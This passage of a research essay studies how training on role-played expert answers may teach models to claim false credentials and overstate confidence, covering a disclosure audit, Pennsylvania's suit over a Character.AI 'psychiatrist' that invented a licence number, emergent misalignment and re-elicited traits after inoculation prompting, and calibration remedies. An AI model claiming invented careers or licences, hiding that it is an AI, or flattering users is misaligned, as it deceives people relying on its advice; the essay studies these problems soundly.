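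$$p = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{FPR} - \text{FNR}}$$

For the financial adviser's first answers, the formula gives $(0.354 - 0.090)/0.884 \approx 0.30$, below the observed 35.4%. For the neurosurgeon's, it gives about $-0.06$, which is impossible, so the judge must have wrongly flagged fewer of those answers than the formula assumes. Some of the 3.8% it flagged may still be errors, and the true rate could be close to zero.

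Diep was the only human annotator and also wrote the rules that the judge followed, so both may make the same mistakes. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also one of the sixteen models tested. These problems could shift the figures by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from nearly 100% to 36%. The narrow range of models is a more serious limitation. The newest dates from August 2025, and the audit includes none of the closed models behind services such as ChatGPT.

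### Why some models disclosed and others did not

Models' average disclosure rates across the professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% (DeepSeek-V3). Disclosure was only weakly correlated with model size, and the correlation was not statistically significant ($\rho = 0.24$, $p = 0.37$). Google's Gemma 3, for example, disclosed about as often with 4 billion parameters (34.7%) as with 27 billion (32.7%).

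Some pairs of models suggest that later training matters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B comes in two versions with the same size and architecture, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. The direct version disclosed in 73.0% of responses and the reasoning version in 24.4%. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 are also the same size, and R1 disclosed in 17.6%. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's two open reasoning models disclosed in 70.4% and 64.6%. All six models from Meta and Mistral, none of them reasoning models, disclosed in about 20% of responses or fewer.

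The audit has no information on what went into each model's training, so it can't test whether the models with low disclosure learned from more role-played data, as the transfer view might suggest. It is at least as plausible that some developers may have trained their models harder to stay in character, or to follow whatever the prompt says about them. Adding a line to the prompt that asked for honesty about their nature raised disclosure considerably, so the models were able to disclose while in role.

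### What the audit implies for a student model

If training on role-played experts often taught models to claim credentials, some sign of this should appear when the prompt is empty. Diep found hardly any. With an empty prompt, models disclosed that they were AI in all 800 first answers, even though the question asked about "expertise" and so almost invited them to describe a career. This counts against the idea that current models have learned to claim a career by default.

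The strength of the evidence from the sixteen models' honesty under an empty prompt depends on whether any of them had learned from role-played expert data with the role prompt removed. If none had, their honesty shows only that ordinary training doesn't teach models to claim credentials they lack. If several had, it would be good evidence that the habit is rare or that later training removes it. Nobody outside the companies that trained the models can say whether any of them learned from such data.

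The neutral questions were also about the model itself. A developer can easily train a model to give a standard answer about being an AI when asked where it came from, and that answer would hide a habit that shows up on other questions. The transfer view predicts false claims mainly on questions that sound like the expert's own field. A model that answers Diep's first question honestly might still write "in my practice" in response to a question about migraines, a topic Diep did not ask about.

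The results under professional roles are weak evidence of dishonesty in the models, because the prompts gave them human careers. A model that recounts a surgical residency after being told it has been a surgeon for 25 years is roughly following its instructions. But the claim is still false for a user who can't see those instructions.

For distillation, the more useful question is what such a model would contribute as a teacher. With Diep's neurosurgeon prompt, it would leave out any AI disclosure in about 96 of every 100 answers to the first question. Suppose, with an invented mixture, that a developer takes a tenth of the training answers to that question from role-played neurosurgeons and the rest from a plain assistant that always discloses. A student that learned the average would omit the disclosure in about

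$$0.1 \times 0.96 + 0.9 \times 0 \approx 10\%$$

of its answers.

However, real training sets contain few questions like this one. Most instructions are about topics like atoms or eclipses, not the speaker's education, so credential claims would enter the data mainly as asides. A filter like ExpertPrompting's would catch some of these, and a few thousand examples in which the assistant truthfully explains what it is might outweigh such asides. Until someone trains a student model on this kind of data and counts how often it claims credentials, the transfer view's prediction about them remains plausible but unsupported.

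### The psychiatrist on Character.AI

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbot characters for other users to talk to. On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued the company over a character called "Emilie". The following account is the state's side of the case, taken from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

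An investigator for the state opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie" from many results. The site described the character as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By mid-April users had interacted with it about 45,500 times. When the investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time, the chatbot mentioned depression and asked if he wanted to book an assessment. He asked if it could assess whether medication might help, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

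The chatbot then claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practised for seven years and registered as a psychiatrist in the UK. When asked whether it also had a licence in Pennsylvania, it answered "I actually am licensed in PA" and gave the number PS306189, which isn't valid for practising medicine in the state.

The public description of "Emilie" mentions neither Pennsylvania nor a licence. Unless the character's creator had written more that is not public, the model made up the number to answer the investigator's question. This goes further than GPT-3.5's "As a physicist", which only repeated the role. A patient who asks where a doctor is licensed is trying to check the doctor's authority, and the chatbot gave false evidence in reply.

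Character.AI did not comment on the suit itself. *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson told reporters the site's characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer. The disclaimers also warn users not to rely on characters for professional advice. *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI after its chatbot allegedly told a state investigator* (Levy, 2026) quotes a company statement that everything the characters say "should be treated as fiction".

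This defence has some merit, because "You are her patient" invites the user to play a part, and someone who knowingly accepts isn't deceived by a made-up medical school. The defence is weaker for someone who has real symptoms and asks whether the chatbot is licensed in their state. That question sounds like an attempt to step outside the fiction, but the chatbot answered in character.

The case provides no evidence about distillation. The law firm Dechert describes "Emilie" as a user-created character, so the claim to be a psychiatrist began with a user's description. The investigator's conversation can't show what the underlying model learned in training or whether it would have called itself a doctor without that description.

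The suit's current status is unclear, as searches in early December 2026 found no ruling, dismissal or order pausing it. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, but US law exempts many actions that governments bring to enforce their regulations, and Pennsylvania's suit may be exempt. On 2 December, the company named a buyer for the platform and its models, at a price of over $32 million, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

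The sale may matter for training data because adult users' chat histories will pass to the buyer with the platform, and some presumably contain conversations with characters posing as doctors. A developer who trained a model on those conversations without the character descriptions would be using role-played expert data, most of it unchecked by any expert. Forty attorneys general filed a notice about the bankruptcy, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) mentions characters that present themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a report on a small news site, the states want any buyer to remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys, and to be barred from training models on chats beyond the uses people agreed to.

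### What the law lets a role claim

Pennsylvania's suit relies on its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence from practising medicine or offering to do so. The state doesn't have to show that anyone was harmed. According to an analysis of the case by the law firm Cooley, the act covers practising medicine, purporting to practise it, and claiming to be authorised to practise it, through a title or otherwise. Cooley concludes that the act appears easy to violate, since a false claim to a licence may be enough even if the chatbot gives no treatment.

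The act regulates what a "person" may do, and the petition accuses the company, not "Emilie", of practising medicine. The court may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot's claim to be a doctor counts as its operator's claim. Delaware has addressed such claims more directly. Cooley reports that the state's House Bill 191, enacted in 2026, bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "doctor" or "registered nurse", and from practising medicine or obtaining a licence to do so.

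Cooley also warns operators not to rely on disclaimers, because a disclaimer can serve as evidence that a company knew the law. It recommends setting limits in the model and in content moderation. Under federal rules, software that diagnoses or treats disease may count as a medical device, whatever the company calls it. The state laws could face a challenge, because a presidential order of December 2025 calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and sets out ways to contest state rules that conflict with it.

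These laws apply to what the public is told, so a developer probably couldn't excuse a false credential claim by saying the model learned it from training data. If anything, distillation would make the claim harder to defend. Character Technologies can argue that a user invented "Emilie" and that other users chose to play along. But if a student model told someone with an ordinary medical question that it was a doctor, no user would have written that role, and the person asking wouldn't have agreed to role-play.

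The laws fit the other kinds of overstatement less well. An official can look up the licence number PS306189 in a register and find that it's invalid, but has no similar way to check whether "almost certainly a tension headache" was 30 points too confident. A model that never mentions a licence but writes every answer in the style of a consultant's letter would not break a ban on titles, though a regulator could still ask whether its advice amounts to practising medicine.

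### How readers respond to an authoritative answer

Credential claims and confident wording matter because people may rely on them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers could judge a model's reliability from its wording alone. The study is indirect evidence here because the models it used (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) were not playing experts. But its evidence is about readers, who have probably changed less since 2024 than the models have.

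The researchers first recorded the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, then had it write an explanation. Participants saw the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. The study had 301 participants. Most of those who saw the multiple-choice questions, which ranged from high-school to professional level, lacked the expertise to check the answers themselves.

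People who read the models' usual explanations tended to overestimate how often the answers were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, which lowered accuracy to 55% for GPT-3.5 and 50% for PaLM 2. A participant who expected the models' normal performance would have guessed too high.

A second experiment avoided that problem by comparing different explanations with one another. Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations in all nine combinations of three lengths and three levels of certainty. Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length came with no gain in accuracy.

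The effect of length matters for role-played expert data because ExpertPrompting's detailed identities made GPT-3.5's answers longer. A student model that learned to write at that length might win more trust from readers even if its accuracy and stated confidence did not change. The overconfidence gap would not capture this increase because it does not measure readers' trust.

Readers also benefited when the researchers selected explanations whose certainty matched the model's internal probability. Their estimates came closer to the truth, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An expert register that sounds equally sure about everything would remove that benefit.

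Warnings may not offset the trust that an authoritative manner creates. In a 2024 user study by Metzger and colleagues, cited by Diep, an authoritative conversational style increased people's trust in a chatbot, and telling them beforehand that it might be inaccurate did not reduce that trust. If that holds more widely, it weakens Character Technologies' case for relying on disclaimers to protect users. Diep also cites a study of AI financial advice by Reani and colleagues, which linked greater trust to how human the system seemed. Neither study tested an invented career, so how much a claim of "25 years of experience" adds to a reader's trust is still unknown.

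Cautious wording doesn't solve the problem either. In the neurosurgeon conversation that Diep prints, the model described thousands of operations but also acknowledged uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge. A reader wary of overconfident chatbots would find little to object to, and might trust this one more because good surgeons talk that way. The earlier finding that expert roles can make answers more cautious is therefore less reassuring than it seems, because a role might match a model's confidence more closely to its accuracy while also giving readers a false reason to believe it.

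Medical disclaimers could correct a reader's impression, but a 2025 analysis by Sharma and colleagues, cited by Diep, found that they have become less common in successive generations of models. Role-played data is one of several possible causes. Developers who see disclaimers as a defect, as HuatuoGPT's did, can also train them away without role-play. Newer models may also have less need to send people elsewhere, if their medical answers have improved. Whatever the cause, a patient who sees neither a disclaimer nor an AI disclosure can judge the answer only by its wording.

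## How honest signals of expertise could be trained

When readers have only an answer's wording to go on, an honest answer would make clear how likely it is to be right, what it is based on, and whether it comes from a person or an AI. A human specialist's job title conveys much of this, because "consultant neurologist" implies exams, years of practice and someone to complain to. A model has none of these, so it has to give the information directly. For example, it could say, "Probably a migraine, about 70%, going by the symptoms you describe; I'm an AI and can't examine you."

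Developers can work towards such answers when they write the training data, choose the input the student sees with it, set the confidence figures, and deploy the finished model. The evidence for all of these remedies is indirect, because none of the training experiments below used role-played expert data, and the one experiment with an expert role prompted models that were already trained.

### Rewriting the training answers

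A developer who likes the detail and structure of role-played answers could keep the professional content and rewrite the rest. The invented answer below is for someone who has had a burning feeling behind the breastbone after meals for two weeks.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Role-played | In my twenty years as a gastroenterologist, I've seen this hundreds of times. You have acid reflux. Take 20 mg of omeprazole each morning before breakfast, and don't eat within three hours of going to bed. |
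| Credential claim deleted | You have acid reflux. Take 20 mg of omeprazole each morning before breakfast, and don't eat within three hours of going to bed. |
| Rewritten | This is probably acid reflux (about 80%), going by where and when you feel the burning. I'm an AI, so I know this from medical texts, not from treating patients. Taking 20 mg of omeprazole each morning before breakfast for two weeks often helps, as does not eating within three hours of going to bed. See a doctor if it continues, or if you have trouble swallowing or lose weight. Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm or jaw or you feel breathless, because heart problems can feel similar. |

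Deleting the claim removes the lie about a career, but "You have acid reflux" is as certain as before. In symbols, let $k$ be the credential claim and $b$ the rest of the answer. The teacher wrote both in role $r$, and deleting $k$ leaves the student to learn

$$P_T(b \mid q, r) = \sum_k P_T(k, b \mid q, r)$$

The rest of the answer is still conditioned on the role, so the student learns to write it as a role-played gastroenterologist would, which may differ from the plain answer, $P_T(b \mid q)$.

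The 80% in the rewritten answer is a placeholder for a figure the developer has to measure. A model that rewrites the data has no data on how often the student will answer such questions correctly, so any figure it generated would be another unsupported claim.

The stated basis also has to be true when the student gives it. HuatuoGPT's role-played doctor had a real diagnosis in its prompt, so the teacher could truthfully have written "your records show", but the student has no records. "According to the latest guidelines" has the same problem unless the student can look up the guidelines.

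A language model used to rewrite 52,000 answers will introduce some errors and miss some claims. Even a few missed claims could matter if most of them concern one subject. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful or malicious answers when the researchers said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful or malicious when they said they were bored on a fishing trip. Poisoned recipes are far more extreme than boasts about a career, so the rate may be different for those. But a developer who cleans every subject except medicine could similarly get a student that seems honest in general tests but mentions "my patients" when someone describes a symptom.

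### Keeping the role prompt in the student's input

A developer can also leave the answers unchanged and keep the role prompt in the student's training input, so that the student learns to associate the doctor's manner with that prompt rather than with medical questions in general.

The best evidence that this might work comes from research on inoculation prompting. Developers using this technique add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training inputs, then leave it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it by training GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions, using example answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training on these answers taught the model both habits. When the researchers put "You always speak in Spanish" before each training example, the model later almost never used Spanish without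 that line, but it still often wrote in capitals.

Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the training answers are less surprising. If an instruction already makes Spanish likely, the model is under little pressure to use Spanish everywhere. The extreme case is a model that trains on its own role-played answers with the role prompt still in place. It already gives those answers with the right probabilities, so the average update is zero:

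$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid q, r)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(a \mid q, r)\big] = 0$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which training would move the model's weights $\theta$ to make answer $a$ more likely. The expert's manner doesn't spread to plain questions, but the model also learns nothing useful unless the developer has selected the better answers or the teacher is a stronger model.

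Tan and colleagues also tested a more serious problem called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated subjects. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training input greatly reduced the broader malice on three datasets, though the models still learned the narrow habits.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on flattery, among other things, in a separate paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a small Gemma model on maths conversations in which the user was always right and the assistant always agreed and praised them. The model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Most of the training instructions stating that the user's solution was correct reduced this false agreement. Instructions to praise the user reduced the praise, but mostly not the false agreement.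 Likewise, an instruction that names a profession could confine the professional tone to the role without reducing the overconfidence.

The exact wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, which can guide the choice of instruction. The correlations were 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases, and in the fifth no instruction brought out the trait.

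By this rule, "You are a neurosurgeon" should work fairly well against credential claims, since finished models readily invent a surgical career under that prompt. It is less clear whether the prompt would help with overconfidence, because no experiment has properly tested whether the role raises a model's confidence in its own answers. For overconfidence, a direct description such as "You sound certain even when you are guessing" might work better.

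This is all extrapolation, because neither team tested expert roles. In the closest test, Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model about two invented characters, "Bob", who answers in Spanish, and "Alice", who answers in capitals. They then used "You are Bob" or "You are Alice" as the inoculation prompt. Bob's name worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but Alice's had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals. A role prompt can therefore replace a direct instruction, but not reliably.

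Keeping the role prompt could also suppress traits the developer wants. In the GPT-4.1 experiment, the instruction about Spanish made the model somewhat less likely to learn to write in capital letters. A student model might similarly learn to give the expert's complete, clearly structured answers only when the prompt contains the role, and plainer answers otherwise.

### How the trait comes back

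Inoculation prompting hides a trait more than it removes it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could make their insecure-code models malicious again, even though it asks for good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts could also bring a trait back, whether they resembled the inoculation prompt or meant the opposite. This happened less, but didn't disappear, when the models trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning.

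Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured how far the trait returned. They trained Qwen models on bad advice about medicine, law, finance, security or extreme sports, with an inoculation prompt in the input. With no system prompt, 1.2% of the smaller models' answers were misaligned. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised this to 48.1%, though some of that may be the models simply following an instruction to be malicious.

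The researchers then tried many other prompts. For the smaller models, the best predictor of whether a prompt would revive the trait was how closely the model's internal state resembled its state during training (a rank correlation of 0.89). Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor (0.67), so a developer can't find all the risky prompts by reading them.

This is especially a problem for expert roles because people will keep using them. A company might deploy a student with the prompt "You are a helpful medical assistant", which is close to the roles in its training data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Inoculation Adapters* that prompts like this can revive a trait. After inoculation prompting on dangerous sports advice, the risky prompts included those that gave the model a job in the same field, such as helping customers at an adventure sports shop, and those that negated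 the inoculation prompt. "You are not a doctor" could therefore conceivably bring back some of the doctor's manner in a student trained with the role prompt.

Riché and colleagues replace the special prompt with a small set of added weights, called an adapter, trained on data that shows only the unwanted trait. They attach this adapter to the model and freeze it while they train a second adapter on the real data, then delete the first and keep the second. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training pushes the second less strongly toward it.

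In three setups where inoculation prompting left hidden triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of this method. Across nine setups, however, it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. More elaborate versions kept more of it but left more triggers. The uncertainty ranges were wide, so the size of any advantage is unclear. The wanted traits included technical terminology and explicit statements of confidence, which a developer would also want in an expert's answers. Applying the method to expert roles would require a separate dataset of unwarranted certainty and invented careers.

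### Replacing confidence figures with measured success rates

None of these methods tells a student what its confidence should be. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce, who showed why a teacher that can see the solution sets too high a target, also proposed a remedy called calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD). It works as follows:

1. The student attempts a question several times without help, and a program marks the attempts. If 5 of 8 are right, the student's measured success rate is $5/8 = 0.625$.
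2. The student writes another answer that ends with its confidence, for example "Confidence: 0.95". The training program replaces 0.95 with 0.625.
3. The program makes the same change in the material that only the teacher sees, such as a worked solution ending in "Confidence: 1.0".
4. The teacher scores every token of the revised answer, and the student learns to match it. The student still learns to reason from a teacher with the solution, but the confidence it learns reflects its own success rate.

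The program repeats the measurement during training, so the target rises as the student improves. A single measurement is rough. With 8 attempts and a success rate of 0.625, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.625 \times 0.375}{8}} \approx 0.17$$

or 17 percentage points. These errors partly average out over thousands of questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that 8 attempts were enough in practice. With fewer, the student stayed overconfident.

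The researchers added CaOPD to the two distillation methods they had already tested, SDFT (which shows the teacher a demonstration) and SDPO (which shows it a successful attempt).

| Model and task | Method | Gap without CaOPD (points) | Gap with CaOPD (points) | Accuracy without CaOPD | Accuracy with CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | SDFT | 48.1 | −11.8 | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| | SDPO | 12.9 | −3.3 | 80.6% | 80.3% |
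| Qwen3-8B, tools | SDFT | 32.0 | −0.7 | 67.6% | 70.6% |
| | SDPO | 31.1 | −5.7 | 66.2% | 70.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | SDFT | 43.0 | 8.1 | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| | SDPO | 31.9 | 22.7 | 63.0% | 64.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, tools | SDFT | 30.5 | 17.0 | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| | SDPO | 30.5 | 11.0 | 68.0% | 67.6% |

CaOPD brought average confidence closer to accuracy in all eight cases, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. Olmo stayed overconfident throughout, but CaOPD overcorrected Qwen, which became underconfident in all four cases, though only trivially in one. In the worst case, Qwen answered 50.0% of science questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged 38.2%.

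In that worst case, Qwen was underconfident on average but must still have been overconfident on some answers. Its expected calibration error was 0.266, more than twice the size of the average gap, and the two would have been equal if Qwen had been underconfident at every level of stated confidence.

CaOPD made the confidence figures more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen on the tool task with SDFT, a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one 55.5% of the time, up from 8.5%. Some of the benefit carried over to a new subject. When the model was trained on tools and tested on chemistry, its calibration error was still poor at 0.358 with CaOPD, but clearly better than the 0.599 without it.

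This method is harder to apply to role-played expert data, because no program can mark advice about chest pain as reliably as a multiple-choice answer. For open-ended questions, Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the success rate from how consistent the model's answers are, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. CaOPD also changes only the stated confidence, so a student model could learn to write "This is definitely acid reflux" and then state 60% confidence.

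### Reading confidence from a model's internal state

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* addresses that mismatch between tone and figure. The researchers use a probe that reads the model's internal activity after it has reasoned but before it answers, and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. They replace the model's own confidence figures with these estimates as targets. In one example, when asked which UK city first became a European City of Culture, in 1990, the model chose York with 85% confidence, and the probe lowered this to 66%. The right answer is Glasgow, so 66% is still too high, but it is better than 85%.

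A second language model then checks whether the wording suits the new figure. For example, it would reject an answer that says "definitely true" beside a confidence of 35. This check doesn't edit the answers, so it can't add errors to them. A developer could use the same check on role-played answers, though it might reject many of them if the expert always sounds certain.

The researchers trained some students on the probe's estimates and others on measured success rates like CaOPD's, keeping the rest of the training the same. On three factual tests outside the training data, the original Qwen3-14B had a calibration error of 0.542. Students trained on success rates had an error of 0.227, and those trained on the probe's estimates had 0.113. Training on the probe's estimates averaged over all attempts at a question lowered the error to 0.099. Accuracy was about 28% for all three kinds of student,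 slightly above the original model's 26%.

A student trained with the original confidence figures left in had a calibration error of 0.522, almost as high as before training. Editing the credentials in a role-played answer but keeping its unjustified confidence would probably also leave the student poorly calibrated.

The success rates matched the model's true accuracy on the training questions more closely than the probe's estimates did, but students trained on them were worse calibrated. The researchers suggest this is because a student can learn to report what its internal state already encodes, while a success rate also contains variation that the student can only memorise question by question. They didn't test CaOPD itself, which updates its figures during training, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe would beat it.

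The probe requires access to a model's internals, and the tests covered only short factual and multiple-choice questions. The probe also can't detect errors that the model makes consistently. When the model gave the same wrong answer however the researchers ordered the options, the probe still gave that answer a 67% chance of being right on average. This method could therefore assign high confidence to a popular medical myth repeated by a role-played doctor.

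### Rewarding accurate confidence

The developer can also correct confidence after distillation, through reinforcement learning. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$y - (c-y)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

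$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $c$ equals its chance of being right $p$, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.36 if it states 60% and about 0.24 if it states 95%. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, it would expect 0.6 whichever confidence it stated. The first term, $p^2$, still rewards the model for being right more often.

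The Salesforce team compared RLCR with GRPO, which rewards only right answers. RLCR had lower calibration error in all four comparisons, but its accuracy was 3.8 to 8.7 points lower. When Olmo was tested on science questions, RLCR also had slightly lower calibration error than CaOPD (0.229 against 0.241), but CaOPD was 10.6 points more accurate. The Salesforce team developed CaOPD, so it had more reason to tune that method than RLCR.

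The reward formula may be one cause of the lost accuracy. At a stated confidence of $c$, a right answer scores $2c$ more than a wrong one. A model that states 10% confidence gains only 0.2 by being right, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward, so it has less incentive to improve on hard questions. RLCR has the advantage of targeting overconfidence whatever its cause, whether an expert voice or earlier grading. Like CaOPD, it needs answers that someone can mark.

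### Instructions at deployment

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the trained model's prompt. After finding that professional roles made models much less likely to disclose that they were AI, Diep tested three changes to the neurosurgeon prompt. The same sixteen models answered the same four questions about their expertise, giving 3,200 responses for each version.

| Change to the neurosurgeon prompt | Responses with an AI disclosure |
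|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Replaced "You are" with "You are roleplaying as" | 12.4% |

The specific instruction nearly tripled disclosure, while the general one barely helped. Models may have taken "honesty" to mean being honest in character, for example by playing an honest neurosurgeon. Describing the role as role-play lowered disclosure, perhaps because the models took it as a request to stay in character. Diep's experiment can't confirm either explanation.

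The specific instruction raised disclosure by more than 10 percentage points in 12 of the 16 models, but its effect ranged from a fall of 8.0 points to a rise of 89.5. A developer would have to check its effect on the particular model. Diep tried the instruction only with the neurosurgeon role, and some of the disclosing responses may still have described an invented career.

The instruction also applies only when someone asks about the model's nature, so a patient who asks about heartburn could still get an answer that begins "In my practice". To prevent this, the developer needs cleaner training data or a broader instruction, such as one that forbids claims of personal experience in any answer. A developer could also give the teacher Diep's instruction while it writes the training data, but this would add honest disclosures only to the answers to the few questions about the speaker.

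### Whether honest answers are less useful

HuatuoGPT's developers might object that this would bring back the evasive chatbot they were trying to replace. A patient wants to know what is wrong and what to do, and an answer full of caveats may not help with either.

A model can state its confidence and still answer directly, however. The rewritten reply about heartburn still names a diagnosis and a dose. The probe-trained students and those trained with CaOPD stated much lower confidence than before, while answering about as accurately or more so. RLCR's lower accuracy is a real drawback, but it is specific to that method and not a general result of training models to be honest.

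The objection is stronger against models that are well calibrated but give every answer the same confidence, because their figures don't help a user decide which answers to check, as varied figures would. For example, a model might state 90% confidence on 50 questions and get 45 right, then state 30% on another 50 and get 15 right. A user who checks only the answers below 50% will check 50 answers and catch 35 of the 40 errors. The model is more useful to that user than it would be to someone reading 100 answers stated with equal confidence, 40 of them wrong.

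Underconfidence is harmful too. Someone who ignores any answer with a stated confidence below 40% will miss good advice from a model that states 38% when it is right half the time. Honest answers can also be long. The rewritten reply is more than twice as long as the original, mostly because of the advice on when to see a doctor, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raise readers' trust even when they are no more accurate. A short disclosure and a single confidence figure are therefore better than a caveat in every sentence.

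People may still rate such answers lower. Reward models often give higher scores to confident wording whether or not the answer is right, so preference training after these remedies could partly undo them.

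## How to test for overstated authority

This section proposes an experiment to test whether these remedies work and to distinguish between the three views of role-played data. Nobody appears to have run it, and the figures in the worked examples are invented.

### Five copies of one student

The tester starts with an open model as the student and a somewhat stronger model as the teacher. The teacher answers the same 10,000 medical and legal questions, all with known answers, once plainly and once under an expert role. It ends every answer with a confidence figure. The tester then trains five copies of the student:

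- **Neutral:** the teacher's plain answers.
- **Prompt removed:** the teacher's expert answers, with only the question as input.
- **Prompt kept:** the same expert answers, with the role prompt in the input.
- **Reworded:** the plain answers rewritten in an expert register, with the same facts, caveats and confidence figures.
- **Corrected:** the expert answers without the role prompt, but with each confidence figure replaced by the student's own success rate on that question, as in CaOPD, and the wording adjusted to match.

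The neutral copy is needed because imitating a stronger model can make a student overconfident even when that model isn't role-playing. The reworded copy shows how much of the effect comes from sounding like a professional.

To rewrite the answers, the tester could adapt a prompt from *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026). The prompt contains a list of hedging expressions and an instruction to match an answer to their level of confidence without changing its meaning. Someone would still have to check a sample of the rewritten answers for altered facts.

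The answers also need to be about the same length, since expert identities lengthened GPT-3.5's answers and readers trust longer explanations more. Having the teacher write several answers to each question and keeping those of around 120 words is safer than trimming, which could remove the caveats because they often come last. Each profession should have one fixed role description, because ExpertPrompting's tailored identities revealed parts of the answer. The tester should also delete openings such as "As a physicist", as ExpertPrompting did, to find out what remains after ordinary filtering.

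Comparing the teacher's accuracy and confidence with and without the role, before any training starts, would test whether the role makes it more confident in its answers (premise 6). No experiment has tested this properly. If confidence doesn't rise, the case for an inherited overconfidence gap becomes much weaker, though the student could still learn to claim credentials.

### What each view predicts

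The predictions below are for plain questions without a role, compared with the neutral copy, unless the table says otherwise.

| Copy | Usefulness view | Transfer view | Other-causes view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt removed | More accurate, with no wider gap and no credential claims | Wider gap, and some credential claims in the trained professions | Gap within a few points of the neutral copy's |
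| Prompt kept | More accurate, at least when given the role | Little change on plain questions, but a wider gap and credential claims when given the role | Little change with or without the role |
| Reworded | Clearer answers, with the same accuracy and gap | Expert register, and a wider gap only if assured prose raises the confidence figures | Little change in the gap |
| Corrected | As accurate as the prompt-removed copy | Smaller gap than the prompt-removed copy, but as many credential claims | Much smaller gap, until later reward training widens it again |

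Suppose the neutral copy is overconfident by 30 points, the reworded copy by 32 and the prompt-removed copy by 37. The expert register would account for 2 points and the rest of the role for another 5. Supporters of either the transfer view or the other-causes view could cite that result, so the tester should decide before training how large a difference would matter.

The tester should then put every copy through the same preference training and measure them again. If this training widens the gap by 15 points in all five copies, it matters more than the role did. If it removes the differences between copies, developers who always use preference training have less reason to worry about role-played data.

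The corrected copy's gap alone can't show which of the three views is right, because all three are consistent with accurate confidence figures helping. The copy is more useful for showing what remains after the correction, particularly credential claims.

### What to measure

| Measurement | How to take it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of answers that match the known one |
| Overconfidence gap | Average stated confidence minus accuracy |
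| Whether confidence separates right from wrong answers | AUROC |
| Certainty of the prose | A score from 0 to 1 for the wording, with any confidence figure removed |
| Willingness to decline | Share of questions declined, counted separately for answerable and unanswerable ones |
| Credential claims | Share of answers that claim a licence, degree or professional experience |
| AI disclosure | Share of answers that identify the speaker as an AI |

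The tester should take each measurement with and without a role prompt, both in the professions used for training and in others, such as engineering and accountancy. Otherwise, a student model that adopts the doctor's manner only on medical questions would pass a general test.

Comparing four copies with the neutral one on seven measurements in four settings gives 112 comparisons. At the usual 5% significance level, five or six would look significant by chance even if the copies were identical. The tester should therefore name the main comparisons in advance. The obvious choices are the prompt-removed copy's overconfidence gap and its credential claims on plain questions in the trained professions.

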